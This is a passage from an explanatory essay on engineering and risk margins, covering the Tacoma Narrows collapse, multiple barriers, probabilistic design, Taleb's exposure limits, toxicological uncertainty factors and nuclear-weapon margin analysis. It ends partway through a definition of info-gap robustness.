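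The federal investigators concluded that the bridge could safely resist "all static forces, including wind", and that its materials and workmanship were of a high order (reprinted in Griggs, 2022). They added that the usual criteria for static forces "do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces". In terms of the general rule, the designers had a *g* for the steady push of the wind but none for flutter.

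A reserve of stiffness would probably have saved the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. The original design, by state engineer Clark Eldridge, would have cost $11 million and stiffened the roadway with open trusses 25 feet deep. The bridge designer Leon Moisseiff replaced the trusses with solid girders 8 feet deep, and the cost fell to about $8 million. The finished bridge was three times as flexible as the Golden Gate Bridge, previously the most flexible. WSDOT reports that leading engineers who have studied Eldridge's design believe a bridge built to it would still be standing.

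Bridge designers of the 1930s valued deep trusses mainly because they limited movement from traffic and temperature changes. Such trusses would also have protected the Tacoma Narrows Bridge against flutter, though nobody used them for that purpose. Moisseiff's theory implied that the bridge didn't need so much stiffness, so he left them out. Overbuilding can therefore protect against a failure mode nobody has considered, but whether it does is largely luck, and a more refined theory can give engineers a reason to remove the excess.

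Flutter was already partly known in 1940, when it destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Wind had destroyed several lighter suspension bridges in the 19th century, most recently in 1889, and the designers of the Brooklyn Bridge had made it stiff partly for that reason. Four months after the Tacoma Narrows collapse, the engineer J. K. Finch wrote that these difficulties "had simply been forgotten". The US government now requires wind-tunnel analysis for every bridge built with federal funds, which adds flutter to the list of failure modes that designers must check.

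### Failures that were never on the list

Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that safety factors have a general weakness, which Tacoma-style failures illustrate, although the paper does not discuss that bridge. (Fauriat used a language model to write the text.) Every analysis covers a finite list of variables and failure modes, which Fauriat calls its "frame". If analysts leave something out, it does not appear in the results, and their error bars do not widen to allow for it. Analysts who apply a factor of 1.5 to the load assume that the right failure modes are on the list and that anything missing is similar in size to what is there. Fauriat concludes that safety factors are "structurally silent" about a failure that was never on the list.

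This seems to contradict Hansson, who says that safety factors are meant partly for unknown failure mechanisms. But Hansson also says that a safety factor typically protects against one particular mechanism, and that engineers may use one factor against permanent bending and another against fatigue, the cracking caused by repeated loading.

Separating causes from failure modes resolves most of the conflict. Fauriat's claim is right about unlisted failure modes but too broad about unlisted causes. An undiscovered type of corrosion would still make steel thinner, and a safety factor against snapping covers the loss if it is small enough. Flutter at Tacoma Narrows was a failure mode that the designers had not checked, and their safety factor against the push of the wind did nothing to prevent it.

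Fauriat gives the example of a complex project in which a specialist in heat calculates a temperature and passes it to a specialist in structures, who treats it as a fact. Each handover leaves out the uncertainty, and the final result may have eight significant digits that nobody should trust. Suppose the temperature is wrong and the stress on a part is 20% higher than calculated. A safety factor of 1.5 covers this error, even though nobody had listed it. But if the extra heat melts a seal that the structural specialist never considered, extra strength in the part does not help.

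Toxicologists have a factor for effects they may have missed. Their traditional factor of 100 combines a factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans with another 10 for people who are unusually sensitive. Clausen and Cantwell describe further factors, including one of up to 100 for incomplete data, such as studies that did not look for enough of the possible harms. Dividing the permitted dose by this factor protects people from an undiscovered harm if it begins at doses not too far below those that cause the known harms. This protection also depends on a smaller dose never being more dangerous than a larger one. Fauriat's point about the size of what is missing applies here too, because the factor can cover an unknown effect but nobody can be sure it is large enough.

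Fauriat recommends that engineers deliberately consider a scenario in which they have missed something, and suggests adversarial reviews and "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and asks why. A reviewer in 1938 who knew the history of suspension bridges might well have asked about wind. These methods help engineers identify more possible causes of failure, but cannot show that they have found them all.

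### Several barriers

Engineers can prepare for an unknown failure mode by adding a second barrier that fails in a different way. The *Handbook of Safety Principles* classes such barriers, along with safety factors and margins, as safety reserves.

Hansson's example is the Swedish plan for storing nuclear waste. The waste goes into copper canisters strong enough to withstand all the stresses that engineers can foresee. A layer of bentonite clay surrounds each canister, protects it from small movements in the rock and would filter any radioactive material that leaked out. The canisters and clay lie deep underground, in rock chosen because it would slow any leak to the surface. By the usual standards of probabilistic risk assessment, this whole series of barriers would be unnecessary. Hansson justifies it on the grounds that the copper may fail in some way that the calculations leave out, and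 the clay may then still hold the waste.

A thicker copper canister would have a larger margin against the stresses that engineers have considered. But if copper corroded quickly in some unexpected way, the extra thickness might delay failure only briefly. The surrounding clay would not corrode in the same way, so it could still work. Barriers are most useful when they rely on different physical principles, because a single gap in engineers' knowledge is then less likely to affect them all.

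Multiple barriers protect much less when a single event can destroy them all. Suppose each of three barriers has a one in 100 chance of failing when needed. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance of an event that destroys all three, the overall chance of failure rises about a thousandfold, to roughly one in 1,000. Adding a fourth barrier that the same event would destroy barely lowers that chance.

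Engineers call a single event that defeats several safeguards at once a common cause. The Titanic's watertight compartments protected it against a hole in one part of the hull, but a single iceberg opened more of them than the ship could survive. The lifeboats did not depend on the hull staying watertight, which made them a much better backup than another compartment. Hansson concludes from the disaster that improving early barriers does not justify cutting back on later ones.

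Common causes can be hard to spot because they may have nothing to do with the physical design. A maintenance team may make the same mistake on every backup pump, or several barriers that look different may rely on the same mistaken theory. An analyst who multiplies the failure probabilities assumes there are no common causes.

### Should failure probabilities replace safety factors?

Some engineers have argued that safety factors are too crude and that designers should use the probability of failure instead. Alfred Freudenthal, a pioneer of structural reliability, made this case in *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962). Loads and strengths both vary, so the ratio between them varies too. A single safety factor gives only a central value of that ratio, such as the average, and Freudenthal thought that no particular value of the factor had any further engineering significance.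 He called the probability of failure the "only rational quantitative measure" of safety.

Two imaginary bridges show the force of his argument. Both have an average strength of 200 and an average load of 100, so both have a safety factor of 2. The strength and load of bridge B vary twice as much. If they follow the normal distribution and are independent, the results are:

| | Bridge A | Bridge B |
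|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of strength | 20 | 40 |
| Standard deviation of load | 15 | 30 |
| Standard deviation of strength minus load | 25 | 50 |
| Chance that load exceeds strength | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 44 |

An engineer who looked only at the safety factor would consider the bridges equally safe. Freudenthal's approach also accounts for how long a structure has to last, since a longer life gives it more time to fail. And it can compare a structure that collapses when one part breaks with one whose other parts can take over the load.

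Doorn and Hansson oppose replacing safety factors entirely with probabilistic design, because some dangers cannot be given a meaningful probability. Hansson adds that relying on probabilities can lead engineers to focus on the dangers they can quantify and neglect the rest.

The Space Shuttle is evidence that early risk estimates can be too low. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, collect estimates of the chance of losing the crew on a flight. In 1982 one company put it between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. A year later another put it at about one in 35. A later analysis, which used the lessons of both fatal Shuttle accidents, put the chance on the first flight at about one in 12.

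Defenders of probabilities can reply that a probability can be a degree of belief rather than an observed frequency. Vrouwenvelder explains that structural reliability analysts treat it this way, so they can include doubts about their own models along with ordinary variation in loads. This approach can in principle handle every uncertainty, but he says engineers still use quality assurance and designs that limit the spread of damage as separate protections. He considers completely unknown hazards very rare and thinks that forgotten, neglected or underestimated ones matter more.

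The Tacoma Narrows collapse is a problem for both safety factors and probability calculations. A probability calculation that considered only the steady push of the wind would have given the bridge a tiny chance of failing in a 42-mile-per-hour wind, and would have been as misleading as the safety factor. Freudenthal's method can distinguish bridge A from bridge B, which the safety factor cannot, but it can't account for a failure mode left out of the calculation. Deeper trusses or a wind-tunnel test could have helped.

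Clausen and Cantwell offer another way to reduce the disagreement, by distinguishing the standard that makes a decision right from the method for reaching it. Someone may believe that the best design is the one with the best balance of expected costs and benefits, and still use safety factors because the full calculation would need probabilities that nobody has. The motorist would drive less safely if she tried to work out the expected value of each possible distance from the car in front.

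Building codes already combine the two approaches. The European code sets its target as a reliability index, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between the average margin and failure. Bridge A has an index of 4 and bridge B an index of 2. The standard target is 3.8 over a design life of 50 years, or a chance of failure of a little under one in 10,000. The target rises to 4.3 if failure would have especially serious consequences and falls to 3.3 if they would be minor. Code writers have adjusted many of the partial safety factors to meet such targets, so a designer who only applies the factors is indirectly using probabilities.

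Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a margin to the calculated probability itself. They estimate that just before the Shuttle's 25th flight, on which the Challenger was lost, the real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have found. With a fivefold margin, a space agency that accepted a risk of at most one in 500 would require a calculated risk of at most one in 2,500.

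The fivefold gap comes mainly from the dangers behind the two accidents. Before the accidents, engineers knew that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, but they underestimated how likely these were to destroy it. The "real" risk also leaves out any danger that never caused an accident and that nobody has noticed since.

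## How does limiting exposure differ from predicting the event?

An exposure limit caps the possible loss, so setting one doesn't require knowing how likely the event is. A tourist who leaves most of her cash in the hotel safe limits what she can lose to pickpockets, even if she doesn't know how many work near the station. A margin on a calculated probability, such as the fivefold margin for spacecraft, still depends on the calculation.

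Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) expresses the difference mathematically. Let x be something that happens in the world, such as a change in a share price, and let f(x) be its effect on a particular person. An investor who owns the share, a trader who has bet against it and a passer-by all face the same x, but f(x) differs for each. The investor cannot control the share price, but she can decide how many shares to buy. Taleb concludes that where extreme events matter most, people should work on f(x), which they can understand and partly control, instead of trying to predict x.

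### Correct forecasts and large losses

A forecaster can be right about x and still go bankrupt. Taleb mentions a firm that bet in 2017 that markets would be calmer than other traders expected. The markets were calmer, but the firm failed. To show how this can happen, he uses a contract that pays 1 − x² each day, where x is the day's price movement in standard deviations. The holder makes money on quiet days and loses it on wild ones. Two weeks with the same average movement can then end very differently:

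| | Daily movements | Average movement | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady week | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Quiet week with one shock | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0.71 | −18 |

Someone who correctly forecast the average movement would have no idea which result to expect. Now suppose the contract limited the loss on any one day to 3. The steady week would still earn 2, and the week with the shock would earn 3 instead of losing 18. (In practice, the holder would have to pay for this protection.)

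A trader can think the market will probably go up and still have good reason to bet on a fall, as Taleb (2019) explains in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*. If there is a 70% chance that the market rises by 1% and a 30% chance that it falls by 10%, a bet on a fall usually loses but gains 2.3% on average.

### The four quadrants

Taleb uses two distinctions to work out when bad forecasts are dangerous. One is between simple and complex payoffs. A payoff is simple if it depends only on whether something happens, as with a bet on who will win an election. It is complex if it also depends on how large the event is, as with the damage from an earthquake.

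The other distinction is between thin and fat tails. Human weight has thin tails, so adding the heaviest person in the world to a group of 1,000 people barely changes the group's total weight. Wealth has fat tails, and adding Bill Gates to the same group could multiply its total wealth more than 100,000 times. Taleb treats a distribution as fat-tailed if nobody knows what kind it is. The combinations make four quadrants:

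| | Simple payoff | Complex payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | First quadrant: extremely safe | Second quadrant: safe |
| Fat or unknown tails | Third quadrant: safe | Fourth quadrant: dangerous |

This numbering follows Taleb's 2009 paper. His essay *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008) numbers the second and third quadrants the other way round.

"Safe" here means that errors about extreme events do little damage to the decision. A decision can be safe in this sense even when lives are at stake, since Taleb counts matters of life and death among the simple payoffs. The fourth quadrant is dangerous only for people who could suffer the extreme loss. A biotechnology company can lose what it has invested but may gain far more from a successful drug, so surprises are often good for it. A bank that lends money can at best get it back with interest, so nearly all its large surprises are bad.

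Taleb's advice is to get out of the fourth quadrant. People cannot make earthquakes or market crashes thin-tailed, but they can change the payoff so that it stops growing once the event passes a certain size. An insurer that pays at most $10 million per claim loses the same amount on a claim whether the damage is $50 million or $5 billion. The payoff still varies below the cap, so it is not fully simple, but the insurer no longer needs to know the probabilities far out in the tail.

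### The effect of a cap on the average loss

Suppose that each accident of some kind costs at least 1 (say, $1 million), and that the losses follow a power law with tail exponent *a*:

P(X > x) = x^(−a), for x ≥ 1

If the exponent *a* is greater than 1, the average loss is *a* ÷ (*a* − 1), which is 3 when *a* is 1.5 and 11 when *a* is 1.1. Mistaking one exponent for the other makes the estimated average loss wrong by almost a factor of four. The average error in Taleb's estimates of the exponent from market data was more than twice the 0.4 difference between these two values.

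A cap of *c* on each loss changes the average to

1 + (1 − c^(1−a)) ÷ (a − 1)

The table gives the results for two caps. It includes an exponent of 0.7, which Sornette and colleagues measured for losses from nuclear accidents.

| Tail exponent | Average loss without a cap | Capped at 100 | Capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 0.7 | infinite | 10.9 | 4.3 |

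With a cap of 10, mistaking an exponent of 1.1 for 1.5 makes the estimated average only about 23% too low. Even an exponent of 0.7, for which the uncapped average is infinite, gives a capped average of 4.3. The cap of 100 is much less effective. Taleb notes that insurers sometimes set the cap on catastrophe policies so high that the insurers still depend on estimating the tail correctly.

The cap does not correct for errors in estimating how often accidents happen. If accidents happen twice as often as expected, the total loss doubles on average, with or without a cap.

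Some limits on exposure only shift losses to someone else. If an insurer pays at most 10 per accident, its customers bear the rest, which averages 0.6 per accident with an exponent of 1.5 and 7.9 with an exponent of 1.1. The insurer's costs become predictable because its customers bear the unpredictable part. A factory that keeps less explosive on site instead makes the largest explosions impossible, which protects everyone.

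### Ways to limit a loss

The simplest way to limit a loss is to hold less of whatever might fail. Taleb describes a "barbell" investor who keeps most of her money in short-term government debt and puts a small part into very risky investments. If the risky part is 10%, she can lose at most 10% of her money, as long as the government pays its debts. Borrowing increases the share she can lose. An investor who buys $100 of shares with $10 of her own money loses the whole $10 if the shares fall by 10%.

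Dividing a hazard into smaller units helps if harm grows faster than the size of the event. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) point out that a fall from 10 metres injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from 1 metre. If harm rises with the square of an event's size, one event of size 10 does 100 units of harm, while ten events of size 1 do 10 units altogether. Dividing the hazard into ten would therefore reduce the harm by 90%, even if every small unit failed.

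Separation stops a failure in one place from reaching the next. A region that grows only one variety of potato can lose the whole crop to a single disease, as in the famines of the 19th century. If it grows several varieties, some will probably survive. Quarantine is a temporary form of separation. Port officials who isolate every arriving ship for 40 days don't have to know which disease it carries, although the method fails if symptoms take longer than 40 days to appear.

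A company can also introduce a product in stages. If it sells a new device to 1,000 people before selling it to a million, a serious defect may harm only the first 1,000. Taleb and colleagues add that people can use what they learn from small failures to improve the next version, but they learn nothing from a failure that destroys the whole system.

Each of these methods requires somebody to measure how much is at stake and enforce the limit, but not to estimate how likely the failure is.

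### Limits that depend on a model

Many banks limit their traders' "value-at-risk", the loss that a bank expects not to exceed on, for example, 99% of days. Unlike an exposure limit, this restricts an estimate of the loss rather than the loss itself. Taleb gives the example of a bank that is 99% sure of losing no more than $1 million. If it does lose more, it may lose $10 million or $100 million.

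*Multiplicative Contractions, Additive Recoveries* (2026), a study of how financial firms adjust their risks, sets out a standard form of the limit. If daily price changes follow the normal distribution, then

largest permitted position = risk capital ÷ (2.33 × volatility)

Volatility is the standard deviation of daily price changes. If those changes are normally distributed, the price falls by more than 2.33 standard deviations on 1% of days. Suppose a trader's limit is set so that a fall of that size would lose his $10 million of risk capital. He may then hold about $215 million when volatility is 2%, and $429 million when it drops to 1%. If the price then falls by 10% in a day, he loses $43 million, more than four times his capital. With a fixed cap of $100 million on the position, he would have lost $10 million.

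The limit therefore allows the largest positions when markets have been calm, which is dangerous if the calm is misleading, as it was for the Swiss franc before its peg to the euro ended.

A trader can also satisfy a value-at-risk limit while taking an enormous risk. Suppose a deal has a 99.5% chance of earning $1 million and a 0.5% chance of losing $500 million. It loses about $1.5 million on average, but a 99% value-at-risk calculation shows no loss. The deal may appeal to a trader who receives a share of any profits and does not pay for the losses.

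Earlier work by Armstrong and Brigo showed that a value-at-risk limit does not restrain traders with limited liability at all if the bank applies it only once. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) finds mathematically that continuous checks do discourage excessive risks during a market crisis, because they effectively cap the size of the position at every moment. This works for simple holdings such as shares. A trader in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other prices, may still be able to postpone losses and breaches of the limit indefinitely.

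Taleb also objects that risk estimates encourage people to take risks even when they know the numbers are unreliable. In testimony to the US Congress, *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, he cites an experiment in which German judges rolled dice before choosing a sentence. The sentences were 50% longer when the dice showed a high number. The experiment shows that irrelevant numbers can influence professionals, but it did not test bankers or risk models. Taleb recommends simple, "hard" measures of risk that do not use probabilities.

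One clear advantage of value-at-risk over a fixed cap is that it distinguishes between investments. A cap of $100 million on any position treats government debt and shares in a new company alike, although the shares are much more likely to lose half their value.

### Repeated exposure

A 1% chance of ruin each year becomes a chance of about 63% over a century, because the chance of surviving all 100 years is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. A yearly risk of 0.1% gives a risk of about 10% over the century, and 0.01% gives about 1%. Separate risks also add up. Someone with ten independent activities, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of ruin, faces a total risk of about 1% a year.

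Taleb and colleagues argue that people should treat any real risk of total ruin as inevitable, because anyone who keeps taking the risk will eventually be ruined. This is true only if the risk does not keep shrinking. If it starts at 1% a year and falls by a tenth every year, the chance of ever being ruined is only about 10%. The time span also matters, since a constant yearly risk of 0.01% adds up to less than 1% over a human lifetime but about 63% over 10,000 years. In his book, Taleb recommends asking how much a repeated risk shortens the life expectancy of the person or institution that takes it.

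Averages across many people can hide this danger. If 100 people each visit a casino once and the 28th loses everything, the 29th can still play. If one person plans to visit on 100 successive days but loses everything on day 28, they cannot keep playing. A lone gambler therefore cannot rely on the average result of the 100 visitors, although the casino can.

An exposure limit can reduce a ruinous loss to a setback. Suppose an investment has a 99% chance of growing by 10% each year and a 1% chance of becoming worthless. An investor who puts in all her money every year will have, on average, about 5,000 times her original wealth after a century. But that average comes entirely from the 37% of cases in which the investment never fails, and she has nothing in the other 63%.

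Now suppose that at the start of each year she invests only half her wealth and keeps the rest somewhere safe. A bad year then costs her half of what she has, but she can continue investing. In a typical century, with one bad year, she ends up with about 63 times her original wealth. The limit greatly lowers her average result, to about 78 times.

### Capped losses that happen together

A cap on each loss does little to limit the total if many losses happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses for up to $500,000 each. If separate fires destroy 20 of them in a year, the insurer pays at most $10 million. If the houses are all in one city and an earthquake destroys them, the insurer may have to pay $5 billion. Taleb acknowledges in a footnote that the maximum loss on a collection of capped claims can become so large that it hardly differs from an uncapped one.

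The 25% cap on a bank's exposure to one borrower has the same weakness. FSI's *The treatment of large exposures in the Basel capital standards* (2018), a summary from an institute that supports bank supervisors, explains that the rule does not cover concentration in one industry or region. A bank could therefore lend 20% of its core capital to each of ten unconnected house builders. If a housing crash left each able to repay only half, the bank would lose all its core capital without breaking the rule.

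One remedy is to limit the total exposure to anything that could cause many losses together, such as one city or one industry. Taleb and colleagues say that total exposure must be lower if the sources of risk are correlated. Another remedy is to combine losses that are unlikely to happen together. *Asymptotic Analysis of Optimal Diversification in Catastrophe Risk Pooling* (2025) describes natural disaster pools that do this by covering separate regions or different hazards, such as hurricanes and earthquakes. Its mathematics assumes that the losses are independent, and the benefits are smaller if they are not.

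Sharing losses can even increase the danger if the individual losses have no cap. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) prove in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that this happens with independent power-law losses whose tail exponent is 1 or less. Suppose ten companies each face one such loss with an exponent of 0.7, and none can survive a loss greater than 100. On its own, each company has a 4.0% chance of failing. If they share the losses equally, any single loss above 1,000 makes all ten fail, and the chance of at least one such loss is 7.7%. With an exponent of 1.5, sharing would reduce each company's chance of failure from 0.1% to about 0.03%.

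*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concludes that someone who must bear a fixed amount of such extreme losses should take them all from one source. But a low enough cap on losses removes the problem. If no loss could exceed 100, all ten companies would survive, whether or not they shared. A cap of 10,000 would leave the 7.7% chance unchanged.

### Harm that spreads

Limiting the initial size of a hazard does little if the harm grows by itself. Halving the amount of explosive in a room removes roughly half the energy of an explosion, but an epidemic can grow from very few cases. If each person with a new disease infects two others, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. An outbreak that starts with two cases reaches that number in the ninth round, so halving the initial number of cases delays the epidemic by only one round.

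Taleb and colleagues distinguish harm that stays local from harm that spreads. To contain harm that spreads, people have to block the routes it travels along. Firebreaks can stop a forest fire however it started, and isolating patients can stop an epidemic if officials do it before the disease escapes. Similarly, according to FSI (2022), the cap on banks' large exposures is partly meant to make the most important banks less interconnected, so that the failure of one is less likely to bring down others.

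It can be hard to tell in advance whether harm will spread. Taleb and colleagues regard small amounts of nuclear power as a local risk but genetically modified crops as a global one, because the crops can breed with wild plants and spread beyond control. They use this to argue for strict precaution. Someone who rejects their biological claim about crops can still accept the distinction between local and global risks.

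### Harm that arrives at full scale

Staged introduction works only if problems appear while few people are exposed. Suppose a company tests a medicine on 1,000 patients for a year and then sells it to ten million. If the medicine causes organ damage after five years, all ten million may have taken it before anyone notices. A longer trial would help only if it lasted more than five years, and nobody would know beforehand how long it needed to be.

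Small trials can also mislead when harm begins only above a threshold. Taleb and colleagues compare fragile systems to a coffee cup, which survives many small tremors undamaged but breaks in one large earthquake. The early experiments with natural gas had a similar flaw, because the gas clouds were too small to explode in the open air.

Some hazards cannot be scaled down to limit the loss. If a particle collider could destroy the Earth, running it less often or at lower energy might make disaster less likely, but a disaster would still destroy the whole planet. The only effective exposure limit would be not to run the collider at all, and deciding whether to run it requires some judgement about whether the danger is real.

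### Does choosing a limit require a forecast?

A critic might object that exposure limits still depend on judgments of probability. Nobody can limit everything, so people must decide which dangers are plausible enough to deserve a limit. They must also decide how strict to make each limit, and a strict one makes little sense if the danger is extremely unlikely and the activity is valuable.

People can often base an exposure limit on how much loss they can withstand. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, for example, caps a bank's exposure to any one borrower so that the borrower's sudden failure does not endanger the bank's solvency.

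People can also find out how badly a shock would harm something without knowing how likely the shock is. *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012) proposes measuring how an object responds to stress, and treats losses that accelerate as stress increases as a sign of fragility. Suppose a bank would lose $1 million if share prices fell by 5%, $4 million if they fell by 10% and $16 million if they fell by 20%. Because each doubling of the fall quadruples the loss, the bank can see that a large fall would be disastrous and reduce its holdings, even if it cannot predict when prices will fall. Taleb and colleagues similarly argue that scientists can judge whether harm could spread through a system by studying its connections, "without computing probabilities".

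This answers only part of the objection. If loans to each borrower are capped at 25% of core capital, a bank can lose everything it has lent to three of its largest borrowers and still have some of that capital left. With a cap of 50%, two such failures would use it all up. A regulator who prefers 25% must think that several large failures close together are likely enough to guard against. But this judgement can be much rougher than the one a risk model requires, because the regulator does not have to say which borrowers will fail, or whether the chance is one in 100 or one in 10,000.

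A bank stress test covers only the scenarios that somebody has thought to test. A bank that studies falling share prices learns nothing about how much it could lose through fraud. A cap on the total amount lent to one company limits the loss on those loans whatever the cause, because the bank cannot lose more than it has lent.

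## How large should a buffer be when the probabilities are unknown?

The safety margin needed depends heavily on how the load varies. Suppose a designer wants the load to exceed the capacity no more than one year in a million. If loads follow the normal distribution, the capacity must be about 4.75 standard deviations above the average. For a load that averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 15, a capacity of about 171 units is enough.

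Now suppose the designer knows the average and the standard deviation but not the distribution. Cantelli's inequality, a theorem that holds for every distribution with a finite standard deviation, puts an upper limit on the chance that a load is at least *k* standard deviations above its average:

chance ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + k²)

To bring this limit down to one in a million, *k* must be about 1,000, which means a capacity of about 15,100 units. The theorem covers even a load that stays just below its average almost every year and jumps 1,000 standard deviations above it once in a million years. Few real loads behave like that, but the average and standard deviation alone are not enough to rule it out.

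If loads follow a power law that starts at 1, a one-in-a-million chance of failure requires a capacity of 100 when the tail exponent is 3, and 1,000 when it is 2.

| Load | Capacity for a one in 1,000 chance of failure | Capacity for a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, average 100, standard deviation 15 | 146 | 171 |
| Unknown distribution, same average and standard deviation | 574 | 15,100 |
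| Power law from 1, exponent 3 | 10 | 100 |
| Power law from 1, exponent 2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Power law from 1, exponent 1.5 | 100 | 10,000 |

Making failure a thousand times rarer takes only 17% more capacity under the normal distribution, but about 32 times the capacity under a power law with an exponent of 2. If a designer aims for a one-in-a-million chance of failure and assumes an exponent of 3 when the true value is 2, the actual chance is one in 10,000.

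Cantelli's inequality does not apply to distributions with the fattest tails, such as a power law with an exponent of 2 or less, because their standard deviation is infinite. A designer who relies on the standard deviation of past loads may not notice the problem, because any set of recorded loads has a finite one.

Safety margins work best when the load has thin tails or a physical maximum. A 10-cubic-metre tank can hold only about 10 tonnes of water, so an engineer can design its supports without knowing how often it will be full. When the tails are fat, a sufficient margin usually costs too much, and capping the loss is more practical, as insurers do when they limit the payment on each claim.

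### Safe doses of chemicals

Toxicologists set margins without calculating a probability of harm. Their traditional factor of 100 covers differences between species and between people, and they use further factors for other gaps in their knowledge. Clausen and Cantwell list the usual values:

| Reason for the factor | Usual value |
|---|---|
| Humans may be more sensitive than the animals | 10 |
| Some people are more sensitive than others | 10, sometimes as low as 1 |
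| The study was too short to show long-term effects | less than 10 |
| Data are missing | 1 to 100 |
| Other concerns, by expert judgement | less than 10 |

Suppose rats show no harm from 50 milligrams of a substance per kilogram of body weight per day in a 90-day study. A toxicologist might divide that dose by 10 for the difference between rats and humans, 10 for sensitive people, 5 for the short study and 2 for missing data. These factors multiply to 1,000, so the permitted dose is 0.05 milligrams per kilogram per day, or 3.5 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram person. According to EXTOXNET's *Dose-Response Assessment*, a guide from a toxicology information network, the combined factor generally does not exceed 1,000.

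*Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (2013) traces the default factors of ten to an arbitrary factor of 100 that Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in the 1950s. They meant it to cover differences between species, differences between people and interactions among the many chemicals in food. In 1957 an international committee on food additives accepted the same figure "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". By the early 1980s toxicologists had split the 100 into a factor of ten for differences between species and another for differences between people, which left nothing for interactions.

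In 1993 the toxicologist Renwick further split each factor of ten into two, one for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and one for how its tissues respond. His evidence on differences between people came from a few medicines and a sweetener, mostly in healthy adults. He chose a factor of 2.5 for differences in how people's tissues respond, although the data supported a higher one. He kept the product of all the factors at 100 so that his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

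An arbitrary factor can still work well, and decades of use might have revealed one that was much too small. But decades of use are a weak test for chemicals, because harm from low doses is often too rare to measure, and doctors may be unable to tell which of several possible causes was responsible.

The law also doesn't define how much protection the factors should provide for chemicals that do not cause cancer. Hattis and colleagues proposed that regulators should be 95% confident that a permitted dose would cause even a minimal harm in fewer than one extra person in 100,000. The 2013 review concludes that nobody can tell whether doses set with the usual factors meet this standard.

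A dose with no observed harm may not be harmless. If a dose harms one animal in ten, a test on ten animals still has a 35% chance of finding no harm, while a test on 50 has only a 0.5% chance. A small study therefore tends to produce a higher permitted dose, which is the opposite of what a cautious regulator wants. Some toxicologists prefer to fit a curve to all the results and start from a cautious estimate of the dose that causes a chosen level of harm. A small study then produces a lower starting dose, which gives companies a reason to run better ones.

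Clausen and Cantwell use an invented example to show that dividing a dose by 10 can be less cautious than it seems. A chemical causes no observed blindness in rats at 4 milligrams per kilogram. The statistics suggest that the true harmless dose for rats is between 2 and 7.3, and that humans are between 0.22 and 13 times as sensitive. The highest harmless dose for humans could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 33 milligrams per kilogram. Dividing 4 by 10 gives 0.4, which the toxicologist would call safe. That is more than twice the bottom of the range, so the data do not establish that it is safe.

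### Comparing the margin with the uncertainty

Engineers who look after American nuclear weapons size their margins by comparing them with the uncertainty in their measurements and models. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so it cannot check a weapon by exploding one. In 2001 its weapons laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. The main measure is

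confidence ratio = margin ÷ uncertainty

The *Overview* of the method by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, gives the example of a detonator. The detonator needs 100 volts to work, and tests show that this varies by at most 5 volts. The firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts and the total uncertainty is 15, so the ratio is 3.3. Even if the system supplies only 140 volts and the detonator needs 105, there are 35 volts to spare.

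Engineers can also use the ratio to choose between a larger margin and better knowledge. Raising the supply to 165 volts would increase the ratio to 4.3. Keeping it at 150 volts but halving its variation would increase the ratio to 5. The laboratories use such comparisons to direct their research, and can track the ratio over time to decide when to replace an ageing part.

Goodwin and Juzaitis (2006), in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, say that the ratio should be well above 1 for every critical stage of a weapon's operation. Engineers can calculate it only for failures they have identified. Goodwin and Juzaitis call the unknown ones "the most daunting issues" and recommend outside reviewers and independent "red teams" to look for them. They expect a major surprise in the weapons stockpile every few years.

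A high ratio is hard to interpret unless everyone agrees on what "uncertainty" means. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* found that the laboratories had no agreed definition, so some figures might be one standard deviation and others two. The laboratories tried to choose figures large enough to cover every possible value, but this may be impossible if the errors have long tails.

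In the detonator example, a ratio of 3.3 can correspond to very different chances of failure. If 10 and 5 volts are absolute limits, the detonator cannot fail from low voltage. If they are standard deviations of independent, normally distributed errors, the chance of failure is about four in a million. If they are standard deviations but the distributions are unknown, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the chance is at most one in 21.

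A single number can also hide the difference between variation and ignorance. Suppose nine out of ten devices of one type work. If engineers use two of them, there is a 99% chance that at least one works. Now suppose engineers are 90% sure that every device of another type works, and 10% sure that the design is wrong and none do. Using two still gives only a 90% chance that at least one works. The National Academies recommend that the laboratories look into reporting these two kinds of uncertainty separately.

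### How wrong can a forecast be?

Another approach is to work out how large an error a decision can tolerate. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, defends one such method, info-gap theory. It is meant for cases where people have a model but don't know how wrong it might be.

Suppose a town expects a worst flood of 4 metres and builds a wall 6 metres high. The flood could be 50% higher than expected before water came over the wall, so the wall's robustness is 0.5. In this simple case, robustness is just the safety factor minus 1. The general definition is

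robustness of *q* = the largest α such that R(*q*, *u*) ≥ *r* for every *u* in U(α, ũ)

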